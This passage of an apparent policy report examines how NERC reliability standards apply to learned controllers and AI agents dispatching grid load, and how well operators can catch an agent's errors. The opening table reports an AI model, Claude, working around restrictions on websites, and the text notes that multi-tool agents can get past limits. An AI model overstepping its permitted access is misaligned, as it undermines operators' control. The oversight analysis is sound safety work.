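| Excessive or unclear authority | Xcel, August 2022 | About 22,000 customers | Locked thermostats | No sign of it | Temperature ceiling and exemptions |
| Learned behaviour, with loose authority | Claude, reported October 2026 | Minimal impact, according to Anthropic | Worked around restrictions on websites | Yes | Access controls outside the model |

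The February 2025 loss in Virginia should probably be grouped with the other two losses there, and Litgrid's order should probably be grouped with Finland's bid, but the public accounts give less detail about these two events. Savalia writes that NERC counted two data-centre losses above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW.

Most of the grid failures would have happened without any learned software, but each would also have misled or defeated a learned controller. An agent can't plan well around demand response that doesn't exist, and it can't predict when a data centre will disconnect from the grid if it doesn't know about the counter that triggers the disconnection. A regulator who looked only at neural networks would have missed the largest sudden losses of load. How the software works also matters, because an agent with several tools can get past a limit that would stop a script.

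### Blackouts and missing reports

None of the public records of these cases attributes a blackout to a learned controller or an AI agent. Ordinary software has contributed to blackouts, including the 2003 blackout that spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario after an alarm system failed without warning.

The absence of such a record is better evidence about large blackouts than about small errors. Suppose learned software has caused $n$ failures. Let $r$ be the chance that a failure leads to a public investigation, and $t$ the chance that the investigation traces it to the software. If the failures are independent, the chance that the public record contains none of them is

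$$(1 - rt)^n$$

A blackout across several states would almost certainly be investigated. If investigators traced the cause 80% of the time, the chance that two such blackouts both went unattributed would be only 4%. For a poor curtailment that wastes money or leaves some houses hot, the chance of an investigation, $r$, might be 0.2, and the chance that it traces the cause, $t$, might be 0.5. The chance that ten such failures all went unattributed would then be 35%. These values are guesses, but a poor curtailment is more likely than a blackout to go unattributed.

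Reporting rules mainly cover power outages. In the United States, one trigger for the Department of Energy's emergency form, DOE-417, is the loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour. A locked thermostat would not meet that trigger because it does not cut off anyone's power. A fleet of batteries that charged at the wrong time would not meet it either, unless the mistake led to an outage.

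Reports of failures also arrive late and omit details. NERC took six months to publish its review of the July 2024 event, and the Lithuanian fine came more than three years after the order. Dominion's findings about July 2026 are preliminary. Kinect kept secret how its error happened, and Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. If a learned controller mishandled a grid load this autumn, the public might not hear of it until 2027 or later.

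None of the cases involves a virtual power plant (an aggregator's fleet of small devices run like a single plant) or a battery that software dispatched wrongly. Learned software is most likely to have authority over loads and batteries in these fleets, but their owners have commercial reasons to keep faults private. Few utilities can trace an automated action back to the data behind it, according to the expert Wilden interviewed. Even a utility that wanted to report a learned controller's mistake might therefore record it as a communications fault or a customer's failure to respond.

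Learned controllers have had few chances to cause a blackout, since most of the systems that grid operators describe only make recommendations to people. To learn more from the next failure, investigators would need to know which version of the model was running, what data the software received, what it proposed, which check approved the proposal and what the equipment did. Without a log of these details, they might establish that 20 MW disappeared at 17:05 but not whether a learned rule, an incorrect meter reading or a person caused it.

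## Whether NERC reliability standards reach a learned controller

A legal duty to keep such logs would have to come from a regulator, most obviously NERC for the high-voltage grid. Machine learning does not appear in any of the NERC standards described below. The standards place duties on companies, so they cover a learned controller only when a company on NERC's register uses it for a function that a standard covers.

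### How a NERC rule becomes binding

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, limits NERC's reliability standards to users, owners and operators of the bulk power system and excludes facilities used for local distribution. NERC registers companies by function and has no category for aggregators. Its categories include reliability coordinators, balancing authorities, transmission operators (which run high-voltage lines in real time), generator operators, and distribution providers (the utilities that deliver power over local wires).

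A team of industry experts drafts a standard, companies comment and vote on it, and NERC's board adopts it. The standard becomes enforceable in the United States only once FERC approves it (FERC, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). NERC can then fine companies that break it, and FERC can enforce it independently. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. FERC doesn't write standards, but it can order NERC to produce one on a particular matter by a set date. Canadian provinces adopt NERC's standards under their own laws.

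Much of what NERC publishes lacks the force of a reliability standard. Its May 2026 guideline on large loads is voluntary, and *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* (Henry, 2026) describes it as part of a bridge to later standards. NERC's white paper on AI in control rooms doesn't require a reply. Alerts are slightly stronger. A company that receives a Level 3 alert, the highest level, must report what it has done in response, but NERC can't fine it for doing nothing.

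NERC's large standards projects of 2026 deal with data centres and solar, wind and battery plants, not with software that dispatches load. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, Dziho (2026) recommends fitting AI into NERC's current framework. Dziho rates AI as a moderate risk to the region and calls it a tool, not a replacement for operators.

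### Why a program cannot be a System Operator

NERC's glossary defines a System Operator as an individual at the control centre of a reliability coordinator, balancing authority or transmission operator who operates the bulk electric system in real time or directs its operation. Because the definition covers only individuals, it excludes software. "Bulk electric system" is NERC's term for the equipment its standards cover, broadly everything at 100 kilovolts and above except local distribution. Standard PER-003-2 requires the NERC certificate, which a person earns by examination and keeps through continuing education.

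PER-003-2 requires a balancing authority to keep a certified operator on shift, so it can't replace its last operator with an agent. But the standard doesn't specify how many of the decisions that operator must make. The balancing authority would still comply with this standard if an agent sent every dispatch instruction while the operator was on shift.

The training standard, PER-005-2, comes a little closer to covering the agent. Each company must list the real-time reliability tasks its operators perform, train the operators in them, and verify that they can do each one. If an agent starts choosing which customers to curtail, the operator's task changes from making the choice to checking it, so the company should have to verify the new skill. It has six months to do so, and in that time an operator could be supervising the agent before anyone has verified that they can. The standard also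 lets the company decide what counts as a competent check of an agent.

A second definition, that of an Operating Instruction, is harder to apply to an agent. It covers a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state, status, output or input of part of the bulk electric system. A discussion of options doesn't count, so an agent's draft is not an Operating Instruction until an operator issues it. If the agent sends the message without an operator, on a plain reading it isn't an Operating Instruction, because no operating personnel gave the command.

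The duty to obey an agent's message depends on the definition of "Operating Instruction." Under IRO-001, in the text NERC filed with FERC, transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators and distribution providers must follow a reliability coordinator's Operating Instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. A utility that ignored an agent's message could say it had received no Operating Instruction. The agent's owner could reply that whoever switched the agent on gave a standing command through it. The definition doesn't settle this dispute, so a company that wants others to obey its software should put the duty in a contract or a market rule, as market operators do for five-minute dispatch.

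Messages between programs also lack the read-back step used for spoken instructions, unless a designer adds one. Under COM-002-4, when one person gives another an Operating Instruction by voice, the recipient repeats it and the sender confirms or corrects it, which catches errors such as "30 megawatts" heard as "300".

### Rules about analysis, balance and emergencies

The standards TOP-001-6 and IRO-008-3 require an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes, covering present conditions and what would happen if a line or plant failed. TOP-010-1(i) and IRO-018-1(i) require a procedure for judging the quality of that analysis and telling the operator when it is poor. These standards apply to any method of analysis, so they cover a learned model that contributes to the assessment.

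A demonstration by Dziho suggests that a good procedure would have to look for missed problems as well as overall accuracy. A model trained to flag points with voltage problems on a test network classified 38 of 45 correctly (84%) but missed 5 of the 21 that were at risk. Because the standard lets a company choose its own quality criteria, one that judged by overall accuracy could comply and never tell its operators about the misses. These standards also don't test the choices of a controller that reads the finished assessment and then picks customers to curtail, because the controller isn't part of the analysis. It could make six choices, one every five minutes, between assessments.

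The balancing standards judge results. When frequency is below normal, BAL-001-2 forbids a balancing authority's area control error to stay below $-L$ for more than 30 consecutive minutes, where

$$L = \frac{\beta\, d^2}{|f - f_0|}$$

and $d$ is 0.054 hertz in the eastern grid. Take an area with $\beta$ at 2,000 MW per hertz. At 59.98 hertz its limit is 292 MW, and at 59.95 hertz it is 117 MW. If an agent promised a cut of 300 MW and delivered 180, an area that was otherwise in balance would have an error of about −120 MW. That is within the limit at 59.98 hertz. At 59.95 hertz it is a violation, but only after half an hour.

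This mandatory rule takes the performance view, and it applies the same way whether a neural network or a person caused the shortfall. It has two weaknesses as a check on agents. A large balancing authority can absorb a serious error by one aggregator without approaching its limit, and the penalty falls on the authority, which may know nothing about the aggregator's software.

NERC's emergency rules come closest to requiring a person to decide before load is shed. EOP-011-4, which FERC approved in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024), requires transmission operators to plan for "operator-controlled" manual load shedding and to limit its overlap with circuits that serve critical customers. An agent could rank the circuits for a rotating blackout, but if it opened the breakers on its own, the transmission operator would struggle to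 call the shedding operator-controlled.

The same standard requires balancing authorities to keep critical natural gas facilities out of demand response in extreme cold. According to FERC's order, gas fuel problems were the second-largest cause of generator outages in the February 2021 freeze. A controller that curtailed a gas compressor because it was the cheapest load to cut could shut down a power plant that depends on it for fuel.

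### The 15-minute test and other cyber rules

NERC's cybersecurity (CIP) standards apply to a computer if its loss, failure or misuse would harm the bulk electric system within 15 minutes of when it acted wrongly or should have acted. Software in a balancing authority's control room that can move hundreds of megawatts in one dispatch interval easily meets that test. A day-ahead forecaster doesn't, even if its error leaves too few plants running the next evening. An advisory tool is less clear-cut, because its bad advice does harm within 15 minutes only if an operator follows it at once. A company could argue that the operator's judgement keeps the tool outside the rules, but that argument is weak if the operator can't reliably spot bad advice.

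For software the rules cover, CIP-010-4 requires companies to record a baseline of what is installed and to authorise changes to it. At the most important control centres, they must also test changes before deployment. These tests concern security controls, so a retrained model could pass them and still make worse dispatch decisions than the old one. It is also unclear whether retraining counts as a change to the baseline. A company that lists the model as custom software with a version number would have to treat new weights as a change, while one that regards the weights as data might not.

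CIP-013-2 takes a similar approach to supplier risk. It requires companies to plan how vendors will disclose vulnerabilities, report incidents, prove that software is genuine and control their remote access. It doesn't require companies to ask a vendor what data the model was trained on or how often it makes errors.

FERC (2025) proposed to approve eleven modified cyber standards so that companies could securely use virtual machines and other new technologies, and FERC (2026) refers to the final rule that followed. The forthcoming revisions cover how companies secure such systems but add no test of a model's decisions.

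### Remedial action schemes as a precedent

NERC already has a procedure for reviewing equipment that cuts load automatically. For example, a remedial action scheme might monitor two lines that feed a city and trip 200 MW of load if both fail. Under PRC-012-2, the scheme's owner must send the design to the reliability coordinator before switching it on. The coordinator has up to four months to review the design, and the owner must resolve any reliability problems the coordinator finds.

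Planners then re-examine each scheme at least every five years to check that it still does its job and doesn't interfere with other schemes. They also study what happens if one component malfunctions and the scheme operates when it shouldn't. The grid must stay stable, with flows and voltages within limits and no cascade of failures. Except for schemes with limited impact, each scheme must still do its job when the grid needs it, even if one component fails. After every operation, or failure to operate, the owner has 120 days to analyse what happened. Owners must test most schemes at least every six years.

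NERC defines a remedial action scheme as one designed to detect "predetermined" system conditions and automatically take corrective action. Whether a learned controller fits depends on what has to be predetermined. Write the controller's policy as $\pi$ and the grid's state as $x$. The conditions under which it acts are

$$C_\pi = \{x : \pi(x) \neq \text{do nothing}\}$$

If the company freezes the model before switching it on, $C_\pi$ is fixed in advance, which arguably satisfies the definition even though nobody has written $C_\pi$ down. If the model continues to learn in service, $C_\pi$ changes from week to week and is no longer "predetermined". The controller would then avoid the review, and a company would face less scrutiny for a device whose behaviour it can't predict than for a relay with one threshold.

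Even when a learned controller meets the definition of a scheme, frequent retraining is hard to fit into the review procedure. A scheme needs a new review whenever its owner changes its logic for any reason other than correcting an error. If the owner retrained the model weekly and each review took four months, about 17 versions could be awaiting approval at once. In practice, the owner would have to freeze the model between updates and update it only once or twice a year.

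Some of the review would carry over surprisingly well. To study mistaken operation, planners don't need to understand the model if separate hardware or software enforces its operating limits. They can assume that it takes the worst action those limits allow. If $A$ is the set of permitted actions, the test is whether

$$\text{the grid stays within its limits after } a, \text{ for every } a \in A$$

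For a controller limited to 300 MW, planners would simulate sudden cuts and restorations of that size at the worst time of year. Limiting how fast the controller could change the load would make the test easier to pass.

The rule about failures to operate is poorly suited to learned controllers. Engineers usually satisfy it by duplicating relays and communication links, but a second copy of a trained model would miss the same unfamiliar condition as the first. The miss wouldn't count as a component failure, because every component would have worked. To guard against such a miss, a scheme with a learned trigger would need a backup trigger written by an engineer.

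The definition excludes automatic generation control and automatic sequences that start only when a System Operator initiates them. An agent that waits for approval would therefore not go through the engineering review, and the operator's judgement would have to take the place of that review.

### New rules for data centres

NERC's most urgent work this year concerns how data centres affect the grid. Its Level 3 alert of May 2026, only the third it has issued, lists seven "essential actions", which include studying grid stability every year in areas with computational loads, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication between control rooms and data centres. According to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), which contains the April draft of the alert, NERC thought a stronger alert was necessary because utilities' answers to an earlier one showed that most lacked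 adequate procedures for such loads and were relying on their experience with older kinds of load.

The alert went to utilities and grid operators because NERC did not register data centres. Recipients had until 3 August to answer 30 questions about their progress. According to *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026), NERC issued the alert after seeing load drops and oscillations that happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

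FERC wanted binding rules as well. In July 2026 it ordered NERC to file standards for computational loads by 31 December, because it thought voluntary timelines too uncertain. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, summarises the August drafts:

| Draft standard | Main duties |
|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Study each new site before connection; owners supply and verify models of how it trips, rides through faults and recovers |
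| CLO-002 | Owners supply operating data and obey operating instructions; site operators maintain person-to-person communication and train staff to receive spoken instructions |
| CLO-003 | Owners coordinate protection settings and record disturbances |

According to Texas RE, the second and third drafts borrow language from existing standards, including IRO-001 and COM-002. NERC also had to decide how small a site to register. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) reports that NERC's April proposal covered loads of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts. By August, NERC had raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts.

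The industry approved NERC's standards in a final ballot (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, and PJM submitted a separate one (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The NERC standards will not be binding until FERC approves them and their start dates arrive.

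The August drafts require owners to describe how a site rides through a voltage dip, but they leave the hardest technical question, whether the site must stay connected, for later. Sites in Virginia failed to stay connected in July. NERC must send FERC a plan for the next phase by 1 March 2027. Meanwhile, PJM has been considering its own ride-through requirements (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*).

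All these rules apply to a site because of what it uses electricity for. A cryptocurrency mine that an employee switches by hand would be covered at 50 MW, but a cold store of the same size run by a neural network would not. CLO-001 comes closest to covering the software because it calls for the expected behaviour of the computing equipment, which ought to include a program that cuts power on request. But the planner would receive a model of how the site's load changes, not evidence that the program is safe.

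Meier describes a planned proposal for a later standard that would require data centres to report unexpected operations, investigate the root cause and fix it. If a curtailment program caused the event, the data centre's owner would have to investigate the program.

### A 300 MW curtailment, step by step

At 17:00 on a hot day, a balancing authority expects to be 300 MW short by 18:00. Its operator asks an aggregator to cut load for two hours. The aggregator's agent chooses 150,000 air conditioners that draw 2 kW each and switches them off.

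| Step | What applies | What no NERC standard covers |
|---|---|---|
| The operator decides to call for the cut | PER-003-2 on certification, CIP rules for control-room computers, EOP-011-4 in an emergency | Whether the aggregator really has 300 MW to offer |
| The operator sends the request | The aggregator's contract or market rules | Any duty on the aggregator to obey |
| The agent picks the homes | The aggregator's own checks | Testing, model version, protected customers, logs |
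| Load falls on local circuits | Utility limits and state regulation | Overloads or voltage problems on neighbourhood wires |
| The balancing authority sees the result | BAL-001-2 | The aggregator's responsibility for a shortfall |
| The air conditioners come back | BAL-001-2 again | The size and speed of the rebound |

The first gap is between the control room and the aggregator. Home air conditioners aren't part of the bulk electric system, so it is doubtful that the request is an Operating Instruction. Even if it is, TOP-001-6 requires only registered companies to obey a balancing authority, and the aggregator isn't registered. If the agent ignores the request, the aggregator breaches a contract but doesn't violate a NERC standard.

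NERC's cyber standards classify an automatic load-shedding system as medium-impact if it can drop 300 MW or more under common control without a person starting it, but only if it belongs to an under-frequency or under-voltage scheme that reliability standards require. An attacker who took over the aggregator's servers could drop as much load as one of those schemes, and none of NERC's cyber standards would have applied to the servers.

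The answer depends on who controls the load. If the balancing authority sends an Operating Instruction to a utility registered as a distribution provider, and the utility's own agent switches the air conditioners, the utility must comply and can't excuse a failure by blaming its software. If the 300 MW came from six data centres of 50 MW, all connected at 100 kilovolts or more, their owners would have to obey the instruction under the draft CLO-002. The draft would not cover six sites of 49 MW. In all of these cases, no NERC standard requires anyone to test the agent before it acts.

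NERC is working to give grid operators better information about what happens on local wires. Mali describes a project to include distributed energy resources in operators' assessments, as a group rather than device by device, and Texas RE (2026) reports that the drafts passed a ballot on 7 August. The totals would include home batteries but probably not thermostats, which produce no power. Better totals would help the operator predict what 150,000 homes will do, but they wouldn't put any duty on the company that controls the devices in those homes.

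### Whether existing standards are enough

Supporters of technology-neutral standards can point out that a registered company can't transfer its duties to a program. If a balancing authority's agent upsets the balance of supply and demand, BAL-001-2 applies as it would to a human mistake. A standard for "AI" would have to define the term, and vendors would design products to fall outside the definition. Such a standard also would not have covered most of the documented grid failures.

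A new standard would also compete with other projects for NERC's limited drafting capacity. In August, NERC's Standards Committee discontinued 12 projects of low or medium priority while NERC rebuilds its drafting process, according to Mali. The computational-load standards took only about eight months from authorisation to filing. But even before the July event, a FERC order and two losses of well over 1,000 MW supported the case for them, and learned controllers have no comparable record.

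The case for a dedicated standard is that neutral wording can hide assumptions. NERC's older rules treated loads as passive, and it took a series of sudden disconnections to show that this was wrong for data centres. Its rules on control assume that a person gives commands, which is untrue of an agent that sends its own, and that an engineer writes down the triggers, which is untrue of a scheme that keeps learning. On this argument, NERC should address these assumptions before a failure exposes them.

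The 300 MW case best supports a middle course of extending existing rules to more companies and more automatic schemes. Its largest gaps arise because some companies are not registered with NERC, and a standard for neural networks would not close them because it too would bind only registered companies. NERC could register any aggregator able to switch 300 MW under common control. It could extend the remedial-action review to every automatic scheme above a certain size, however its triggers are set, and count a new model version as a change of logic. It could also require a log of each automated action. These rules would apply equally to a learned controller and a timer. Only the need for a backup trigger in unfamiliar conditions is specific to learned software, and a paragraph in PRC-012 could cover it.

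Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs* describes how NERC widened its register to include solar, wind and battery plants too small to count as part of the bulk electric system. Whether NERC could also register aggregators is a harder legal question. An aggregator that sells demand response into a wholesale market is arguably a "user" of the bulk power system under section 215, but one that only helps a local utility protect its transformers probably isn't, whatever its size. State utility commissions would have to write the rules for the second company's agent, so a fleet spread across five states could face five sets of rules.

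## Whether operators can catch an agent's errors in time

An operator's approval can replace an engineering review only if the operator has time to examine the proposal, information that doesn't come from the agent, and the skill to recognize errors. Researchers have timed people in simulated control rooms and asked how much they trust AI advice. None of the control-room studies described here measured the most important outcome, the share of bad proposals that operators catch.

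### Time available and time needed

The most useful timings come from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with a realistic replica of a control room. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) describes an experiment there with one participant, a power-systems research engineer. He solved seven problems on a simulated 118-bus grid, each involving the loss of a line or transformer. Without AI advice, and excluding repeats, he took 4.8 to 10.1 minutes per problem. His operations manual allowed 15 minutes to correct the most serious voltage violations and 30 minutes for another kind.

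One engineer's times on an unfamiliar grid can't represent a whole profession, but they are good enough to sort grid actions roughly.

| Decision | Time available | Can a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Response of governors, batteries and under-frequency relays | Up to a few seconds | No |
| Automatic generation control | A few seconds between signals | No |
| Five-minute dispatch | Under five minutes | Only an occasional unusual instruction |
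| Serious voltage problem | 15 to 30 minutes | Yes, if the proposal is easy to check |
| Same-day plan to relieve an overloaded line | Hours | Yes |
| Day-ahead schedule | Hours | Yes |

Catching an agent's errors in time is difficult in five-minute dispatch. Excluding repeats, the engineer's fastest solution without AI took 289 seconds, almost the whole 300-second interval, and a market operator may be instructing hundreds of plants at once.

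Faster software doesn't help operators catch an agent's errors in time, because they still read its recommendations at the same speed. The grid assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) produces recommendations in under three seconds and leaves the operator to confirm one. At that speed, software could make 100 recommendations for the operator to read in a dispatch interval.

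Giving operators more time to review a decision means relying on less certain forecasts. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. A day ahead, operators had time to think, but the forecasts disagreed about where lines would overload. As the moment of action approached, the forecasts became more certain but time ran short. An operator who approves a curtailment a day ahead may be relying on a forecast that turns out to be wrong, so the approval should lapse if conditions move outside the range the operator considered.

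### Operators working with AI advice

In half of the main comparison at Pacific Northwest, the engineer also had recommendations from a neural network, which he often ignored. The network recommended cutting off customers too readily, and he solved every problem without cutting anyone off. This is evidence that an expert can overrule bad advice. But the tool was an early prototype, its mistakes were conspicuous, and he didn't trust it. In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust in the tool was about 2 out of 5, compared with 3 or a little more for the written procedures.

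*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an operator who had to work to check a machine learning tool's advice. The network identified places by bus number, but operators know substations by name, so he had to translate. His longest solution with the tool took 15.3 minutes, more than the manual allowed for the most serious voltage problems. On average he was slightly slower with the tool, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

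His distrust also had a downside. In that slowest scenario, he ended up changing the grid about half as much, by the experimenters' score, as in his first attempt without the tool, yet he still rated the tool below the manual. In another scenario, he tested a plan that removed every violation, then left out a step because he decided a simpler plan would do. The simpler plan left violations on the simulated grid. An approval screen would not have caught that mistake, because he made it after the checking was over.

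TenneT has gone further than most operators by putting an AI adviser, GridOptions, into a working control room. It proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead, mostly by switching equipment at substations. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested it on 11 small tasks with all eight senior operators who use it. Nobody failed, four completed every task flawlessly, and the group scored 90 out of 100 for success and 69 for trust. Three of them then did longer exercises and reported almost no workload.

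The success score shows that operators can use the software, but not whether they would notice a bad proposal, because the test contained no bad proposals, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. Operators sometimes did not open the substation drawing, the last step, to see the exact switching actions because they already knew what the actions would be. This reflects ordinary expertise when the tool is right, but it deserves follow-up because the drawing is where an operator would see that the tool had proposed the wrong switch.

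Other projects have developed ways to test this but have not yet published how often operators catch errors. AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity, railways and air traffic control, has defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, including protocols for workload and trust. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which covers the project's work to September 2025, does not report how often operators caught errors. In the United States, *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language-model assistant that suggests actions and simulates them, but leaves the final decision to the operator because the software isn't legally accountable. Its case study tested whether the model could match equipment names between two descriptions of the same grid, and no operator had to judge the model's advice.

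### Automation bias

People who work with a reliable machine tend to rely on it instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. An operator may therefore miss a problem because the software raised no alarm, or follow a wrong recommendation even though the instruments contradict it. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in control rooms has a chapter on human factors.

The grid studies did not measure error rates, so the best evidence on them comes from aviation. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. Some students with the aid also followed it when it was wrong, even though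 accurate gauges in front of them showed that it was wrong. Certified grid operators have far more training than students, so the effect on them may differ in size, but it is probably in the same direction.

The order in which operators see information may also matter. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant, where one group had an extra panel that gave the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. This is useful if the diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, the operator has read an explanation before seeing any evidence against it.

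### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

Oversight can fail when the operator's own display is wrong, as happened in the 2003 blackout, which did not involve AI. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stopped working without warning, and the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines sagged into trees and tripped. Neighbouring grid operators telephoned to ask about lines that appeared to be out, but FirstEnergy's staff discounted the calls because they saw no alarms. They realised at about 3:42 that the alarms had failed nearly an hour and a half earlier. The regional coordinator, which should have provided an independent check, had trouble with its own grid-analysis software for much of the afternoon. Another major line tripped just before 4:06, and the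 outage spread, cutting power to about 50 million people.

The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found that cutting about 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before that last line tripped could have prevented the cascade. The operators had time to act, and some authority and training, but they didn't know they needed to. An agent reading the same failed alarm system would have proposed nothing, and a conscientious operator would have agreed with it. The staff's only independent information came from telephone calls, and they gave more weight to the screen.

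In the hardest scenario of the Pacific Northwest experiment, the program that predicts the effect of further equipment failures could not reach a solution. The engineer had only the manual and, when it was available, the neural network. Conventional tools are most likely to fail when the grid is in an extreme state, which is also when operators most need them to check the agent.

### Alarm floods and lost practice

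Operators also miss problems when their screens show too much information. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki, of the National Laboratory of the Rockies (the renamed laboratory behind eGridGPT), puts a flood of alarms at 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, which is too many for anyone to investigate individually. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues, writing from RTE, the French grid operator, argued that people could not reasonably be given still more to supervise.

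That is a good argument for software that groups and ranks alarms, but not for replacing the alarms with a stream of approval requests. A mock-up in Kroposki's slides shows an assistant's message that frequency is falling, with a yes-or-no prompt to redispatch generation. An operator dealing with an alarm flood has strong reason to press yes.

Operators lose skill more slowly. By choosing curtailments every day, an operator learns which circuits recover badly and which customers have little left to cut. An operator who only approves them gets less of that practice, and needs it most when the software fails. None of the grid studies followed operators long enough to measure this loss. The Pacific Northwest timings give some idea of how much familiarity helps. The engineer needed 7.7 to 9.9 minutes for three of the problems the first time he solved them unaided, and 2.5 to 3.2 minutes when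 he repeated them without the tool, though some of the improvement came from remembering the answers.

A whole utility can come to depend on AI in the same way. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that regulators see new risks for critical infrastructure in the increasing use of AI to manage utilities. The Public Service Commission's September order covers electric, gas and water companies. Utility Dive reports that the order's definition of an AI system includes software that only makes predictions or recommendations, so a tool belongs in the inventory even if a person approves its output. The commission will judge each company's procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI.

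The order opened an inquiry and reported no findings. The first inventories were due in mid-November, and The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says companies will have to report twice a year. A list of uses won't by itself show how much utilities depend on the software. The commission would learn more by asking how often staff reject the software's advice and how long they could run the system without it.

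### Reviewing 288 recommendations a day

Suppose an agent recommends one curtailment or restoration in every five-minute interval, or 288 a day, and 1% of its recommendations are wrong. If $N$ is the number of recommendations, $w$ the share that are wrong and $c$ the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, the number of wrong actions that go ahead is

$$N\,w\,(1-c) = 288 \times 0.01 \times (1 - 0.7) \approx 0.9 \text{ a day}$$

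for a reviewer who catches 70%. At one minute each, the reviews take 4.8 hours a day. If the reviewer instead solved each problem from scratch, at the eight minutes or so that the Pacific Northwest engineer averaged without AI, the work would take 38 hours a day.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong actions per day | Wrong actions per week |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.14 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.86 | 6 |
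| 50% | 1.4 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 16 |

Six wrong actions a week may be tolerable when an agent controls water heaters, but not when it controls neighbourhood circuits. Even a reviewer who catches 95% of the agent's errors lets one wrong action through to those circuits every week.

Operators also reject correct proposals. If this operator wrongly rejects 5% of the 285 correct proposals, that makes about 14 mistaken rejections a day, compared with two errors caught. The agent would be right seven out of eight times that the operator overrules it. After a few weeks of that, many operators would stop overruling it, and $c$ would fall.

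The catch rate may also fall because errors are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment on visual search, a task that resembles baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. People therefore caught 70% of the rare targets, which happens to match the rate in the example, but looking for an object in a picture is a different task from judging a curtailment.

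More accurate software makes the reviewer's job even duller. If the error rate were 0.1% and the operator still caught 70% of errors, they would find one bad recommendation every five days, after about 24 hours of reviewing. Operators are unlikely to stay attentive enough to keep catching 70% under those conditions.

### Ways to improve the catch rate

GridOptions shows operators several strategies with the evidence for and against each, whereas many tools offer one recommendation to accept or refuse. Having to compare strategies should discourage reflexive approval. The eight TenneT operators compared them comfortably, but the test included no bad proposals, so there is no evidence yet that alternatives help people catch errors. Several strategies also take longer to read than one. If they all come from the same faulty measurement, they will all be wrong, however carefully the operator compares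 them.

To guard against the faulty measurement, operators could be required to get an independent reading before they see the agent's proposal to restore 30 MW. They could enter the flow on the affected line from a separate meter or telephone the substation. The evidence for this requirement comes more from failures like the 2003 blackout than from trials. Operators can't make a phone call in every five-minute interval, so the rule makes sense for large or unusual actions. They also need instructions for what to do when the two sources disagree, because FirstEnergy's operators had a second source and dismissed it.

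A company can measure how often its operators catch an agent's errors by planting known errors. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, occasionally inserting the image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag. The company could show a false curtailment proposal on the approval screen and block it from reaching any equipment, even if the operator approves it. If operators catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 83%. Planting 50 errors at one a day takes about seven weeks. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, since an operator who spots an implausible 3,000 MW cut from a warehouse may still miss a 20 MW cut on the wrong circuit.

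Planting errors also helps by making errors less rare. Three a day would roughly double the number in the example. But planted errors could annoy operators or slow them down during a real emergency, so the supervisor needs a way to switch them off.

The obvious remedy for skill loss is for operators to practise without the AI, in a simulator or on quiet shifts. Since 2013 the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, though it does not require this. No trial has measured how many hours of practice a grid operator would need. A company could find out by timing its staff on unfamiliar problems every few months with the AI turned off, and scheduling more practice if they slow down.

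The last option is to have operators supervise limits instead of approving individual actions. An automatic check passes routine proposals and sends the operator only the doubtful ones. How much this helps depends on the share of the agent's errors that the check forwards. Suppose it forwards a tenth of the 288 proposals, which gives the operator ten minutes for each in the same 4.8 hours, and the catch rate on those rises to 90%. If the forwarded tenth contains 95% of the agent's errors, about 0.4 wrong actions a day go ahead, half as many as before. If it contains only 80% of them, the figure is 0.8, barely below the earlier 0.9.

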